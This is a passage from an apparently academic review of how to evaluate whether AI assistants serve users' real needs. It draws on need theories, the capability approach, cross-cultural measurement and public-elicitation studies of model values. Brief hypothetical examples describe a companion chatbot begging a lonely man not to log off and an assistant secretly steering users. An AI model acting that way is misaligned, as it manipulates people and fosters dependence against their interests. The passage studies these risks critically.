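| Inhibiting satisfier | Over-satisfies one need at the expense of others | His loneliness eases, but he gives up sleep and his woodwork to keep talking |
| Singular satisfier | Satisfies one need and leaves the others alone | His loneliness eases and the rest of his life stays the same |
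| Synergic satisfier | Satisfies one need and helps with others | His loneliness eases, and he also joins the choir and starts learning to read music |

Max-Neef adds that the harmful classes usually have different origins: destroyers are imposed on people, pseudo-satisfiers are promoted through advertising or propaganda, and inhibiting satisfiers mostly grow out of custom and habit. A care home that replaced its volunteer visitors with chatbots would be imposing the chatbots on residents, and if a company advertises its chatbot as a friend, that is some reason to suspect the chatbot is a pseudo-satisfier. But origin doesn't determine effect, so an evaluator should probably classify satisfiers by their effects.

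The same friendly transcript could come from any of the five cases. A transcript can contain some evidence, such as the chatbot begging the man not to log off or asking how choir practice went. But most of the evidence in the table concerns his life outside the conversation, and some of it requires estimating how he would have fared without the chatbot.

More data may not settle whether the chatbot is a singular satisfier or a pseudo-satisfier, because the answer partly depends on whether feeling cared for is enough to meet the need. The same question arises for relatedness in self-determination theory. Max-Neef lists prostitution as a pseudo-satisfier of affection, which suggests he would say that feeling cared for isn't enough.

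In Max-Neef's terms, the evening's conversation is the satisfier, and the chatbot is an economic good, an object that makes a satisfier more or less effective. The man could use the same chatbot to rehearse a difficult phone call to his sister, so it makes more sense to classify uses than products. The classification may also need updating because, as Human and Watkins point out, the relationships between needs and satisfiers keep changing as people use AI.

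### Doyal and Gough's argument from participation

In *A Theory of Human Need* (1991), the British scholars Len Doyal and Ian Gough try to derive a list of needs that someone from any culture would have reason to accept. They argue that whatever a person wants to do, she has to take part in some form of social life to do it. She can't take part if she is dead, gravely ill, or unable to form aims and act on them. So everyone needs physical health and autonomy of agency, and serious harm means being unable to take part. Feinberg argues for welfare interests in much the same way.

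Autonomy of agency is the ability to make informed choices about what to do and how to do it. It depends on a person's mental health, her understanding of herself and her culture, and her opportunities to do things that matter. Doyal and Gough add critical autonomy, the ability to question and change the rules of one's society, because an oppressive society may require little of its members except obedience.

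Health and autonomy are too general to measure directly, so they also list eleven intermediate needs:

- nutritious food and clean water
- protective housing
- safe work
- a safe physical environment
- health care
- security in childhood
- significant relationships
- physical security
- economic security
- safe birth control and childbearing
- basic education

Each need has a threshold, roughly the smallest amount that allows the best attainable health and autonomy. A family in a cold, damp flat needs better housing, but once its home is sound it doesn't need a mansion. *What is required for a post-growth model?* (2025), a paper on economic modelling, describes a similar pattern as a saturation curve, in which extra consumption beyond a certain level does less and less to satisfy a need.

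Unlike self-determination theory, Doyal and Gough's theory covers the student's lack of sleep, which damages her health and her ability to choose well. The theory also makes it easier to test whether a chatbot can replace a friend. It lists relationships because people's health and autonomy suffer without them, so researchers can check whether people who rely on chatbots suffer in the same ways.

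The argument establishes less about what makes a life good once these needs are met. The retired engineer who finds his days pointless might have everything on the list. Doyal and Gough could reply that severe aimlessness is a failure of mental health, but if every disappointment counted as such a failure, the list would no longer be limited to needs.

### Capabilities and Nussbaum's ten

The economist Amartya Sen developed the capability approach to compare how well off people are. He distinguishes functionings, the things a person does or is, from capabilities, the person's real opportunities to do or be those things. Someone who is fasting and someone who is starving both go without food, but only the person who is fasting has the opportunity to eat.

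Sen begins by criticising two other standards. Comparing people's resources ignores that they can do different things with the same resources, and comparing their satisfaction is misleading when some have adapted to hardship. The circumstances that determine what someone can do with a resource are called conversion factors. *Beneficent Intelligence* (London and Heidari, 2023) gives the example of an older woman who wants to read library books. The books are no use to her unless she can see, read the language and get to the library, and lives in a society that lets her borrow them.

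This argument tells an evaluator what kind of thing to compare, but it doesn't produce a list. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum produces one by asking which freedoms are so central that a life without them would not be worthy of human dignity. *A Capability Approach to AI Ethics* (2025) stresses that this is an ethical judgement from the start, and that she doesn't try to read it off a theory of human nature. Her ten central capabilities are:

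- life
- bodily health
- bodily integrity, including freedom from assault
- senses, imagination and thought
- emotions, including being able to love and grieve
- practical reason, the ability to form and reflect on one's own idea of a good life
- affiliation, which covers both living with others and being treated with respect
- other species, or living with concern for animals and nature
- play
- control over one's environment, through political participation, property and work

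Nussbaum holds that everyone is entitled to a minimum level of each capability. People may then choose not to use a capability, and *Three Kinds of AI Ethics* (2025) quotes her as saying that "the choice is theirs". This answers part of the charge of paternalism, since a man who has friends nearby but prefers to stay at home has everything the standard requires.

But it makes the evaluator's measurement problem harder. A transcript may show that the man stays at home, but it rarely shows whether he could have done otherwise. If years of isolation have convinced him that the choir wouldn't accept him, he has a real opportunity to join only if his hopelessness doesn't count as an obstacle. Capability theorists can say that it does count, because conversion factors include personal characteristics as well as money and transport. But the evaluator still has to distinguish an adaptive preference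 from a liking for solitude.

### The dispute over fixed lists

Nussbaum thinks the capability approach needs a definite list of capabilities. Some freedoms are trivial, and others are harmful, such as a company's freedom to pollute, so a theory that only recommends more freedom gives no guidance. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sen’s Capability Approach*, a capability theory of justice must specify both which capabilities are valuable and how they should be distributed. Nussbaum keeps her items abstract so that each society can define them in its own way, and she treats the list as open to revision.

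Sen accepts lists drawn up for a particular purpose, and has used short ones himself, but he objects to theorists fixing a single list in advance for every purpose. He thinks the right list depends on what it is for and on social conditions. Public discussion can also change people's minds about what is valuable, but it can't change the list if a philosopher has already settled it.

Robeyns (2003), in *Sen's Capability Approach and Gender Inequality*, also rejects a definitive list, but she offers a procedure with five criteria. The list should be explicit, so that people can dispute it. Whoever draws up the list should justify their method and word the list at a level of abstraction that fits its purpose. They should work in at least two stages, drawing up first an ideal list and then one that takes account of practical limits. The list should include everything important, and no item should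 reduce to another.

Her own list, for studying gender inequality in Western societies, includes domestic work and control over one's time, which are not separate items on Nussbaum's list of ten. She found women worse off than men on some items and better off on a few others.

An evaluator could adapt the procedure as follows:

1. State which assistant the list is for, who uses it, and what decision the scores will inform.
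2. Write an ideal list of the capabilities at stake, ignoring for now whether anyone can measure them.
3. Compare it with existing lists, with research on these users and with what the users say, and explain every addition and deletion.
4. Reword the items so that the people affected can understand and dispute them.
5. Check for important omissions and for items that repeat each other.
6. Draw up a second list of what the test can actually measure, and publish it beside the ideal one.

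Publishing both lists is especially useful because readers can see, for example, that a study assistant's developers thought sleep mattered but had no way to measure it. The procedure doesn't guarantee a good list, since a company could follow every step and still consult only people who agree with it. But a benchmark's list has to stay fixed long enough to compare systems, and a dated version with a published rationale seems a reasonable compromise between Nussbaum and Sen.

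### A formal account of benefit from AI

London and Heidari turn the capability approach into a model of when an AI system benefits someone. It builds on Sen's notation:

$$b = f(x;\, s,\, c)$$

The person's resources are x, which can include an AI system, s is the condition of her society, c is her own characteristics, and f is the way she uses what she has. The result, b, is a set of functionings, in effect one life she could lead. Q is the set of all lives open to her, and Q* contains only those that meet a minimum level of each basic capability. London and Heidari suggest Nussbaum's ten as the basic capabilities. M contains the lives in Q that no other life in Q improves on, judged by her own considered values, v.

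They then state two conditions that any interaction must meet to be morally permissible. A prime marks a set as it is after the interaction.

$$Q^{*\prime} \neq \emptyset$$

$$\forall b \in M \;\; \exists b' \in Q' : \; v(b') \succeq v(b)$$

The first requires that she still have at least one life open to her that meets every minimum. The second requires that, for each of the best lives open to her before, she still have one at least as good by her own values. Because v scores a life separately on each of her goals, she doesn't have to rank every pair of lives, which avoids one of Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' objections to utility functions.

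An interaction is weakly beneficial if it gives a person options that make no difference to her basic capabilities or her plans. London and Heidari's example is a smart speaker that lets someone play music without reaching for a phone. A benefit is meaningful if it improves her basic capabilities or helps her live by her own values, as when a system helps someone in early cognitive decline plan meals and stay independent. For the student who wants to be a lawyer, a finished essay may be only a weak benefit, while help with her argument could be a meaningful one. The model also implies that useful systems create risks, because someone who depends on the meal planner is vulnerable if it fails.

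London and Heidari also explain when paternalism is justified. A man deep in conversation steps onto the wrong train, and his friend pulls him off. The friend acts rightly because he knows what the man would choose, the man is missing a crucial fact, there is no time to tell him, and pulling him off does less harm than the mistake would. An assistant will seldom meet the third condition, since it can usually tell the user what she is missing. Under this model, then, assistants can rarely justify steering people secretly.

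The model doesn't amount to a test because it gives no values for the minimum levels and no way to measure them. London and Heidari also say they don't intend anyone to automate it. The model treats the user's values as fixed, so it can't represent an assistant slowly changing what the user cares about, as Kirk and colleagues fear.

### A capability study of health chatbots

Zhong, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, come closer to a working evaluation. They mapped 369 common questions about sexual and reproductive health to Nussbaum's capabilities and picked four of the questions, such as whether birth control causes depression. Twelve participants each researched one question with three tools: ChatGPT running GPT-4o mini, Google Search, and Layla's Got You, an older chatbot that gives fixed answers to keywords. The researchers observed and interviewed the participants and coded the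 transcripts.

The same feature often helped one person and hindered another. Google let people choose their sources, and a non-binary participant used it to find organisations that openly support people like them. Others found the volume of material exhausting. ChatGPT gave clear answers but often no sources, and one participant said that "because it's given to me so confidently, I do trust it". A more sceptical participant asked for statistics, got links and wanted to check them. An average usability score would hide these differences.

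These themes come from a small, highly educated group in the United States, and the study gives no capability scores that could rank the tools. Zhong and colleagues recorded participants' age, gender and literacy but not their income or insurance, although the framework includes money and access to care among the factors that determine whether information is useful. They also did not check whether anyone later obtained care. Some of the labels also fit loosely. For example, Nussbaum's "control over one's environment" concerns votes, property and work, but Zhong and colleagues apply it to choosing between search results.

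Zhong and colleagues' choice of capabilities shows why Robeyns asks for a justification. They left out two of Nussbaum's ten, other species and play. They describe other species as less central to the subject but give no specific reason for omitting play. That omission is surprising in a study of sexual health, because their own table defines play as being able to experience pleasure and intimacy safely. They recommend that future researchers discuss the selection with the communities concerned.

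### What a test of conversations leaves out

No published benchmark for AI assistants appears to be based on Max-Neef's or Doyal and Gough's theory of need, or on the capability approach. *Envisioning Communities* (2021) proposed judging AI projects by how far they expand people's capabilities and how evenly they spread the gains, but it did not provide a set of test tasks. Existing benchmarks mostly score replies. Hilliard and colleagues, for instance, give a quarter of a point if a reply is "actionable", without checking whether the particular user could act on it.

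Suppose the man who is sleeping in his car asks an assistant where he can go tonight, and it gives him the address of a shelter. The reply could earn full marks even if the shelter is full, charges more than he has or turns away anyone without identity papers. A benchmark built on these theories would have to measure at least three things that the transcript doesn't contain:

- Access: whether the service exists within reach and would take him. Local records of free beds and admission rules could show this.
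- Income: whether he can pay for what the assistant recommends. *What is required for a post-growth model?* argues that modelling affordability means specifying the types and quantities of goods that meet a minimum threshold.
- Institutions: which laws and customs stand in his way. *Agent-based Modeling meets the Capability Approach for Human Development* (2025), which simulates homelessness policy, treats legal and social norms as conversion factors.

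The results would reflect the city's housing as well as the assistant's advice. To separate the two, an evaluator would have to compare similar people in the same city with and without the assistant. She would also have to report results by group, because average access could improve while people without papers gained nothing.

In a cheaper test, simulated users could make the same request but differ in income, documents and distance from the shelter. The evaluator would check whether the assistant asks about these conversion factors and adapts its advice to them. This test would not measure whether anyone found a bed.

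## Testing whether a list of needs holds across cultures

People in most countries use the same few AI assistants, so an evaluator who scores an assistant against one list of needs is assuming that the list fits all of them. Self-determination theorists, Max-Neef, and Doyal and Gough all claim that their lists do. But "universal" can mean at least three things:

- Everyone values the good. Researchers can test this by asking people in many countries what matters to them.
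- Lacking the good harms everyone. Testing this means comparing people who have more of it with people who have less, in several societies, and including people who say they don't care about it.
- The same questionnaire measures the good everywhere. Researchers test this by checking whether people who have the same amount of it give the same answers, whatever country they live in.

A list of needs holds across cultures if people everywhere are seriously harmed when those needs go unmet, whether or not they value what they lack. *Basic psychological need satisfaction, need frustration, and need strength across four cultures* (Chen, Vansteenkiste and colleagues, 2014) cites research in which people who avoided close attachments and called relationships unimportant still benefited when their need for relatedness was met. A man who tells an assistant that he wants no company might be one of these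 people. People everywhere can also value something, such as a win for the national football team, without being seriously harmed when they don't get it.

### What people say they value

Geert Hofstede compared the work values of IBM employees in dozens of countries and scored each country on dimensions such as individualism, which is roughly how far a society expects people to look after themselves rather than rely on a group. He argued that Maslow put self-actualization at the top of his hierarchy of needs because Americans prize individual achievement. Where people are more anxious about uncertainty, security might belong at the top, and elsewhere good relationships might. This is a strong objection to ranking everybody's wants in a single hierarchy. It is a weaker objection to the list of needs itself, because it concerns what people value, and people in a society that ranks esteem low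 may still suffer when others treat them with contempt.

The Israeli psychologist Shalom Schwartz developed a list of values and tested it in surveys, publishing results from 20 countries in 1992. Respondents rate the importance of 56 values, such as choosing their own goals or national security, as guiding principles in their lives. Schwartz sorts these values into ten types, including self-direction, achievement, benevolence and security. He arranges the types in a circle, where neighbouring types tend to be compatible and opposite ones, such as self-direction and conformity, tend to conflict. He thinks the types and the pattern of conflicts between them recur across countries, but he doesn't claim that everyone ranks the types in the same order.

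In *ValueCompass*, Shen, Knearem and colleagues (2025) turned Schwartz's values into a questionnaire, the Value Form, for both people and models. It asks about each value in the context of a particular country and a use of AI (healthcare, education, collaborative writing or public services). They surveyed 112 people in seven countries and put the same questions to five models in eight wordings. They reduced every answer to agreement or disagreement and compared people's answers with the models' using F1, a score from 0 to 1 that rises as the two sets overlap more.

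DeepSeek-R1 matched people best, with an average score of 0.53, and GPT-4o-mini scored lowest, at 0.41. Answers from both people and DeepSeek-R1 endorsed being capable and successful, but people often endorsed national security, while the models' answers largely rejected it. All five models had their lowest scores with Indian participants, between 0.24 and 0.35.

The result for India rests on only 16 people, four for each use of AI, and may partly reflect how F1 is calculated. Shen and colleagues code agreement as 0 and disagreement as 1, so on the usual convention F1 leaves out the values that both sides accept. Suppose people reject 5 of the 56 values and a model rejects 10, including 3 of those 5. The two agree on 47 values, or 84%, but F1 is only 0.40. So if Indian participants endorsed almost everything, the models' scores for India would be low.

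Participants may also have been describing how they want an AI system to behave rather than what they value in their own lives, since many said that ambition, wealth and enjoying life were irrelevant to AI. If so, their answers are useful, but they are not evidence about what the participants need.

### Whether the questions mean the same thing

To test the claim about harm, researchers have to measure the need, usually with a questionnaire. Psychologists often model a person's answer to one item like this:

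$$x = \tau + \lambda\eta + \varepsilon$$

Here x is the answer and η is how much of the good the person really has. The loading, λ, is how much the answer rises when η rises by one point. The intercept, τ, is the answer to expect when η is zero, and ε is everything else that affects the answer. A questionnaire has measurement invariance if it measures the same thing in the same way in different groups. Researchers usually test three levels of it in order:

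1. Same structure (configural invariance): the same items group together in each country, so that the autonomy items go with each other and not with the competence items.
2. Same loadings (metric invariance): an extra point of autonomy changes each answer by the same amount everywhere. Researchers can then compare how strongly autonomy is related to well-being in each country.
3. Same intercepts (scalar invariance): people with equal autonomy give equal answers on average. Only then can researchers compare the countries' averages.

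In an invented example, people in countries A and B have the same level of autonomy, 3.8 on a five-point scale. Because boasting of independence is rude in country B, everyone there rates the item about doing things their own way 0.8 lower than they otherwise would.

| Item | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| I choose what I do | 3.8 | 3.8 |
| My decisions reflect what I want | 3.8 | 3.8 |
| I do what interests me | 3.8 | 3.8 |
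| I do things my own way | 3.8 | 3.0 |
| Average | 3.8 | 3.6 |

Country B's apparently lower autonomy comes entirely from one intercept. The loadings are equal, so the correlation between autonomy and well-being is unaffected. If answers to the last item were unrelated to autonomy in country B, that item's loading there would be zero, and the questionnaire would probably understate how much autonomy matters to people in country B.

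Chen and colleagues had a similar problem when they developed a questionnaire for the three needs of self-determination theory. They gave 42 candidate items to 1,051 university students in the United States, Belgium, China and Peru. Two autonomy items, about having "a real say" and doing things "my own way", didn't fit the Chinese data. Chen and colleagues suspected that in Chinese these phrases suggest independence more than willingness. They removed both, along with one item that was a problem in Peru and one in Belgium. The loadings of the final 24 items didn't differ significantly between the four countries.

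This evidence supports comparing correlations across countries, but not average scores. Peruvian students averaged 4.24 for autonomy satisfaction and Chinese students averaged 3.42, but the gap might reflect a difference in their lives or only a difference in how they answer questionnaires.

Researchers have to repeat these tests for each new version of a questionnaire. Olafsen, Halvari and Frølund adapted this questionnaire for the workplace in *The Basic Psychological Need Satisfaction and Need Frustration at Work Scale* (2021). They found only partial invariance across three Norwegian samples and one English sample, meaning some items worked differently across the samples. In *Psychometric properties of the Arabic version of the Basic Psychological Needs Satisfaction-Frustration* (2021), Zayed, Omara and colleagues tested an Arabic version on 1,082 students in five Arab countries. A test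 like theirs can justify comparing Arab countries with each other, but not with the United States.

The same problem affects the Global Flourishing Study, which uses VanderWeele's measure and follows about 200,000 people in 22 countries. In its first wave, Indonesia had the highest average flourishing and Japan the lowest. Ranking countries this way requires equal intercepts, which some of the questions make doubtful. One asks whether people act to promote good in all circumstances. Someone brought up to be modest might give herself a 6 for conduct that another person would rate a 9. Another asks whether people's relationships are as satisfying as they would like, so a person who has given up hope of close friends can score high.

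Comparisons within a country are safer because people there probably share many habits in how they answer survey questions. Hilliard and colleagues report that, on average across the countries in the study, life satisfaction and happiness were highest among people who were older, married, retired or better educated, or who attended religious services more than once a week. Those patterns could hold even if the ranking of countries is wrong, though they are only correlations.

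### The dispute over autonomy

The social psychologists Hazel Markus and Shinobu Kitayama argued in 1991 that cultures differ in how people understand the self. On the independent view, which they associated with the United States and Western Europe, a person is separate from others and does well by expressing her own wishes and abilities. On the interdependent view, common in Japan and much of Asia, a person's relationships make her who she is, and she does well by fitting in and meeting her obligations. They and other critics concluded that a need for autonomy reflects the independent view. If so, having or lacking autonomy would matter little to the well-being of people in an interdependent society. An assistant that kept urging a Japanese user to decide for herself would then be applying an American idea of what is good for her.

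Some evidence suggests that choice and freedom matter more in some cultures than in others. In a 1999 study by Sheena Iyengar and Mark Lepper, white American children benefited more than Asian American children from making their own choices. The Asian American children were most motivated when someone they trusted had chosen for them. A survey of 39 countries published the same year found that freedom was more strongly linked to life satisfaction in individualistic countries.

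Self-determination theorists reply that both studies concern independence or choice, whereas they use "autonomy" to mean willingness. By their definition, a child who gladly does the puzzle her mother picked is acting autonomously. Chen and colleagues point out that people can also feel pressured into independence, as when parents insist that a teenager make his own decisions before he wants to. In studies of adolescents in Belgium, China and Greece, researchers could distinguish how independently the adolescents made decisions from how willingly they did so. Willingness tends to predict well-being better than independence does.

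The reply answers the objection about choice, but it also makes the theory's claim more modest, since few people would deny that being forced to do things is unpleasant in any culture. Chen and colleagues had good reason to remove the items that suggested independence in Chinese, because those items no longer measured what the theory means by autonomy. But removing them made the questionnaire less likely to detect the cultural difference that Markus and Kitayama had in mind, and the results are only about willingness.

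Those results support the theory. The four countries' scores on Hofstede's individualism scale range from 16 for Peru and 20 for China to 91 for the United States. Students with more autonomy were more satisfied with their lives, even after Chen and colleagues controlled for the students' other needs, family income, and satisfaction with health and finances. Students whose autonomy was frustrated had more symptoms of depression. Neither link differed significantly between countries. Students who had little desire for more autonomy seemed to benefit from it as much as those who wanted it a lot, which is evidence that needing something doesn't depend on valuing it.

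But the main tests used only half the sample, about 130 people per country, so they could easily have missed a modest difference. All the participants were university students, and these links are also only correlations.

The meta-analysis *General Need for Autonomy and Subjective Well-Being* (Yu, Levesque-Bristol and Maeda, 2017) combined 36 samples totalling 12,906 people. Autonomy correlated with well-being at 0.48 in the United States and 0.43 in East Asia, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. This is good evidence that autonomy is related to well-being in both places, but not that the relationship is equally strong. Yu and colleagues calculate that if the true correlation in East Asia were 0.40, their test would have had only a 41% chance of detecting the difference.

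Vite, Patall and Chen (2024), in *Relationships Between Experiences of Autonomy and Well(Ill)-Being for K-12 Youth*, analysed 90 reports on schoolchildren and compared four hypotheses:

- Universalist: autonomy matters equally everywhere.
- Compensatory: it matters more where people seldom get it, as food matters more to the hungry.
- Matching: it matters everywhere, but more where the culture prizes it.
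- Relativist: it matters only where the culture prizes it.

Autonomy was more strongly linked to well-being in East Asia than in the United States, Canada or Northern Europe, which fits the compensatory hypothesis. But it was more strongly linked to low levels of problems such as depression in the United States and Canada than in East Asia or Europe, which is closer to the matching hypothesis. Vite and colleagues excluded studies that measured autonomy only as opportunities for choice, so these differences can't simply be due to studies confusing autonomy with choice.

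Research on how people support someone else's needs may be more useful for evaluating assistants, because an assistant's replies are a kind of support. *Interpersonal Supports for Basic Psychological Needs and Their Relations With Motivation* (Slemp, Field and colleagues, 2024) combined 881 samples totalling 443,556 people and covered support from teachers, managers, coaches and others. The effects were generally stable across cultures, with one exception. Support for autonomy was more weakly linked to willing motivation in more individualistic countries, the opposite of what Markus and Kitayama's view would suggest. Ryan, one of the theory's founders, co-authored both this meta-analysis and Chen and colleagues' study.

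The evidence counts against the relativist hypothesis but doesn't show that autonomy matters equally everywhere. Much of it comes from students, and few of the studies covering several countries, Tay and Diener's survey not among them, tested whether their questions worked the same way in each country. An evaluator has good reason to keep autonomy on a list meant for many cultures, provided it is defined as willingness. The evidence is less helpful for deciding how much weight autonomy should have in each culture.

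### When the judge knows only one culture's satisfiers

A sound list can still produce bad scores. Suppose a woman in Chengdu has a job offer in another city and asks an assistant how to raise it with her parents, whose advice she intends to follow. One reply helps her explain the offer and find out what worries them. Another tells her that it is her life and she should decide for herself. If the metric is "supports the user's autonomy", an LLM judge that associates autonomy with making decisions alone will score the second reply higher. But if she wants to follow her parents' advice, the first reply supports her autonomy and the second pressures her.

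Telling the judge that Chinese people respect their parents' wishes could create the opposite error. Another woman in Chengdu might write the same message because she is afraid of her father. A judge that assumed she was deferring willingly would give full marks to a reply that helped him control her. A better metric would check whether the AI tries to find out how she feels about following the advice.

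More specific metrics don't necessarily solve the problem. Slemp and colleagues list supportive behaviours such as offering choices, giving reasons, acknowledging feelings, and avoiding words like "must" and "should". A judge could easily check for these, but they are satisfiers (ways of meeting a need), and their effect may depend on the language and the relationship. For example, "You should eat something" can be an order in one family and a sign of affection in another.

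Simulated users can make the error harder to notice. A model playing the woman in Chengdu might write like an American with a Chinese name, or like a stereotype of a dutiful daughter. If the judge was trained on similar text, it may rate either version as realistic. In the Value Form results, the models' answers to questions set in India matched Indian participants' answers poorly. This is only indirect evidence of the problem, because that study didn't ask models to play users in a conversation.

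Benchmark developers recognise part of the problem. Hilliard and colleagues say that their dimensions of flourishing may apply differently across cultures and that testing this is outside the scope of their benchmark. Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* that criteria proposed by one group may not generalise to other cultures and ways of life. In ImpactBench, an LLM judge scores conversations between assistants and simulated users. In 83% of cases, most of the experts who reviewed the case agreed with the judge. This suggests that the judge applies the criteria well, but the experts and the judge would also agree on a wrong answer if they shared a cultural blind spot.

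### Checks an evaluator can run

An evaluator can look for these problems before publishing any scores:

1. For each item on the list, say whether the evidence shows that people value it or that they are harmed without it. Surveys of values can't establish a need.
2. Ask people from each group for examples of replies that would meet the need, and of replies that would only seem to. Include both in the judge's instructions.
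3. Write matched conversations. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues pair teenage and adult versions of the same scenario, and an evaluator could do the same with cultures. In one set, change the user's country but keep her willingness to follow her parents the same. In another, keep the country the same and make her either willing or afraid. In this example, the judge's scores should depend on her willingness and not on her country.
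4. Have people from each group score the same transcripts in the original language, and report their agreement with the judge separately for each group. Overall agreement of 83% could mean 90% on 80 American transcripts and 55% on 20 Chinese ones.
5. Replace some of the simulated users with real people from each group, and check whether the assistants still rank in the same order.
6. If real users fill in a questionnaire, test its structure, loadings and intercepts. If only the structure and loadings are the same, compare assistants within each country and don't rank the countries.
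7. When a test finds no difference between groups, state how large a difference it could have missed.

When a check fails, the evaluator must work out whether the fault lies in the list, the metric or the judge. If raters in Chengdu say the woman needs to act willingly but disagree with the judge about which reply helps her do so, autonomy can stay on the list, but the evaluator should rewrite the metric and rerun the matched conversations. If the raters agree with the new wording and the judge still prefers the reply that tells her to decide alone, the evaluator needs a different judge, or people to score those conversations.

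## Asking people about their interests

Philosophers and psychologists wrote most of the lists of needs that evaluators now use, with little say from the people whose interests the lists describe. The alternative is elicitation, meaning any procedure for getting people to reveal or state their interests. Different procedures might well give different answers. The makers of a study assistant, for example, could show a student two replies to her request for an essay and ask which she prefers. They could also have her vote on a rule about essay-writing, interview her about her hopes, send questions to her phone throughout the term, or ask her tutor what is good for students like her.

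### Ratings of replies

The cheapest method is to have people score or rank an assistant's replies. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024) was an early attempt to collect ratings from a wide range of people. Its 1,500 participants, from 75 countries, had 8,011 live conversations with 21 language models, all now old. The researchers aimed for value-laden and controversial subjects, where they expected people and cultures to disagree, and linked each rating to a profile of the person who gave it.

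The profiles are useful because an average can hide who disagrees. If 70 raters from one country like blunt advice and 30 from another find it rude, the average favours bluntness, and without the profiles nobody could tell that the split is by country. But 1,500 people from 75 countries is only 20 per country on average, and most countries probably have fewer because the British and American samples were large enough to match the census. PRISM is therefore better evidence that people disagree than of what people in any particular country want.

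A rating also records a person's preference at one moment, and it depends on which replies they were shown. At nine in the evening, the student would probably rank the finished essay first. If no reply offers to help her write to her tutor, she can't rank that option highly.

### Public input on a model's rules

Developers have also asked the public what rules an assistant should follow. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit organisation, ran an experiment called Collective Constitutional AI. About 1,000 Americans voted on short statements about how an AI should behave and could add their own for others to vote on. The organisers turned the widely supported statements into a constitution, and Anthropic trained a model on it. About half of this public constitution overlapped with Anthropic's own. Votes on short statements leave out people's reasons, which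 later methods such as the moral graph are designed to record.

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a project that started with people's judgements of replies rather than with rules. About 1,000 people in 19 countries, a third of them in the United States, each reviewed between 5 and 20 requests where the ideal behaviour was a matter of opinion. For each request they ranked four replies, explained their ranking, scored criteria that OpenAI had written and added criteria of their own. OpenAI published the answers as a multi-country preference dataset that is newer than PRISM and includes people's reasons.

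OpenAI had a language model, GPT-5 Thinking, rank the same replies according to OpenAI's Model Spec. The participants, who did not have to read the Spec, agreed with the model's rankings about 80% of the time. Agreement was high on honesty, fairness and objectivity. Disagreements were mostly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

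The 80% agreement is less impressive than it sounds. If OpenAI counted pairs of replies, a random ranking would have agreed with people half the time. The ranking model had also learned from human preference data, as OpenAI points out, so it may have agreed with participants even where the Spec gave no clear answer.

OpenAI then used two methods to turn the disagreements into proposed rules. In the first, which was automated, a model looked for patterns, drafted changes to the Spec and kept those that brought the rankings closer to the participants'. In the second, a researcher read the participants' answers and wrote proposals, and a model checked whether the participants' explanations supported them. The researcher noticed some things that the automated method missed. In one conversation, for example, the researcher inferred that participants would want the assistant to recognise an indirect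 sign of suicidal intent.

OpenAI's internal reviewers accepted some proposals for the next version of the Spec, postponed others and rejected the rest for reasons of principle or feasibility. They weighed risks that the participants' task didn't cover, such as whether a more permissive rule would make mass manipulation easier. Such risks are a good reason for a review, but the review also limited the public to advising OpenAI, which made the final decisions.

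Neither project involved much deliberation. OpenAI's participants judged replies without weighing principles against each other, so they could approve of erotica without considering children's safety or emotional reliance. OpenAI also didn't show them the final proposals, so it can't be sure it interpreted their views correctly. A citizens' assembly, in which randomly chosen people hear evidence and argue for several days, would give participants more time to consider trade-offs. But confident speakers can dominate an assembly, and a company can still ignore the result. In a survey by Anthropic, only 15% of Americans trusted AI companies to decide how AI is developed and used. Developers could address some of that distrust by publishing each proposal they reject and explaining why.

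### Interviews conducted by an AI

Interviews let people raise subjects that a questionnaire leaves out, but human interviewers are too expensive to use with tens of thousands of people. For Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI*, published in March 2026, a version of Claude conducted the interviews. Anthropic invited everyone with a Claude.ai account to be interviewed during one week in December 2025, and 80,508 people in 159 countries took part, in 70 languages.

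According to the newsletter article *What do you want from AI?*, the interviewer asked people what they had last used AI for. It also asked, "If you could wave a magic wand, what would AI do for you?" and "Has AI ever taken a step towards that vision for you?" To learn about their worries, it asked whether AI could develop in ways that went against their hopes or values. It adapted its follow-up questions to the answers. Claude then sorted the transcripts into categories and picked out quotations, which Anthropic's researchers reviewed before publication.

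The largest group, 19%, most wanted to do better work. Another 14% wanted personal growth or better well-being, 14% wanted help managing their lives, 11% wanted more free time and 10% wanted financial independence. When the interviewer asked whether AI had taken a step towards what they wanted, 81% said yes. The most common worries were unreliability (27%), jobs and the economy (22%) and loss of human autonomy (22%). About 12% worried that AI was too restricted, a category that included paternalism, and 11% worried that it was too agreeable.

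The method's main advantage is its follow-up questions. Many people began by talking about productivity, but when the interviewer asked what greater productivity would make possible, they spoke of time with their families. A worker in Colombia said that AI had made it possible to cook with "my mother instead of finishing tasks". Asking the worker to rate two draft e-mails would not have revealed this wish for time with a parent, which is much closer to an interest than the preference for faster work.

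Anthropic also counted how many people discussed each of five benefits and a related harm. The table gives the percentage of all respondents who discussed each one, with the percentage who had experienced or observed it in brackets.

| Benefit | Mentioned (seen) | Related harm | Mentioned (seen) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning | 33 (30) | Loss of thinking skills | 17 (8) |
| Better decisions | 22 (19) | Unreliable answers | 37 (29) |
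| Emotional support | 16 (13) | Emotional dependence | 12 (5) |
| Saving time | 50 (37) | Time savings that prove illusory | 18 (17) |
| Economic gains | 28 (19) | Economic displacement | 18 (4) |

People who valued emotional support from AI were three times as likely as others to fear becoming dependent on it. One person in South Korea talked to Claude instead of to a friend during a difficult period in the friendship, then lost the friend and called it "a stupid choice". Evaluators need to know about this kind of ambivalence because it shows where a person's own interests conflict, and an average satisfaction score would hide it.

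Claude assigned each person a single greatest wish but could record several worries, so the percentages don't show that unreliability matters more to people than better work. Someone who wanted time and money equally was counted under only one. Claude models also asked the questions, sorted the answers and selected the quotations, so a misunderstanding they shared could affect every stage. People could test for this by independently coding a sample of transcripts in several languages.

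### Reports from daily life and later endorsement

Interviews depend on what people remember and how they sum up their lives. Experience sampling, which psychologists have used since the 1970s, relies less on memory. Several times a day, participants answer a few questions, now on their phones, about what they are doing, who they are with and how they feel. A researcher can then compare the evenings when a person used an AI assistant with the evenings when they didn't.

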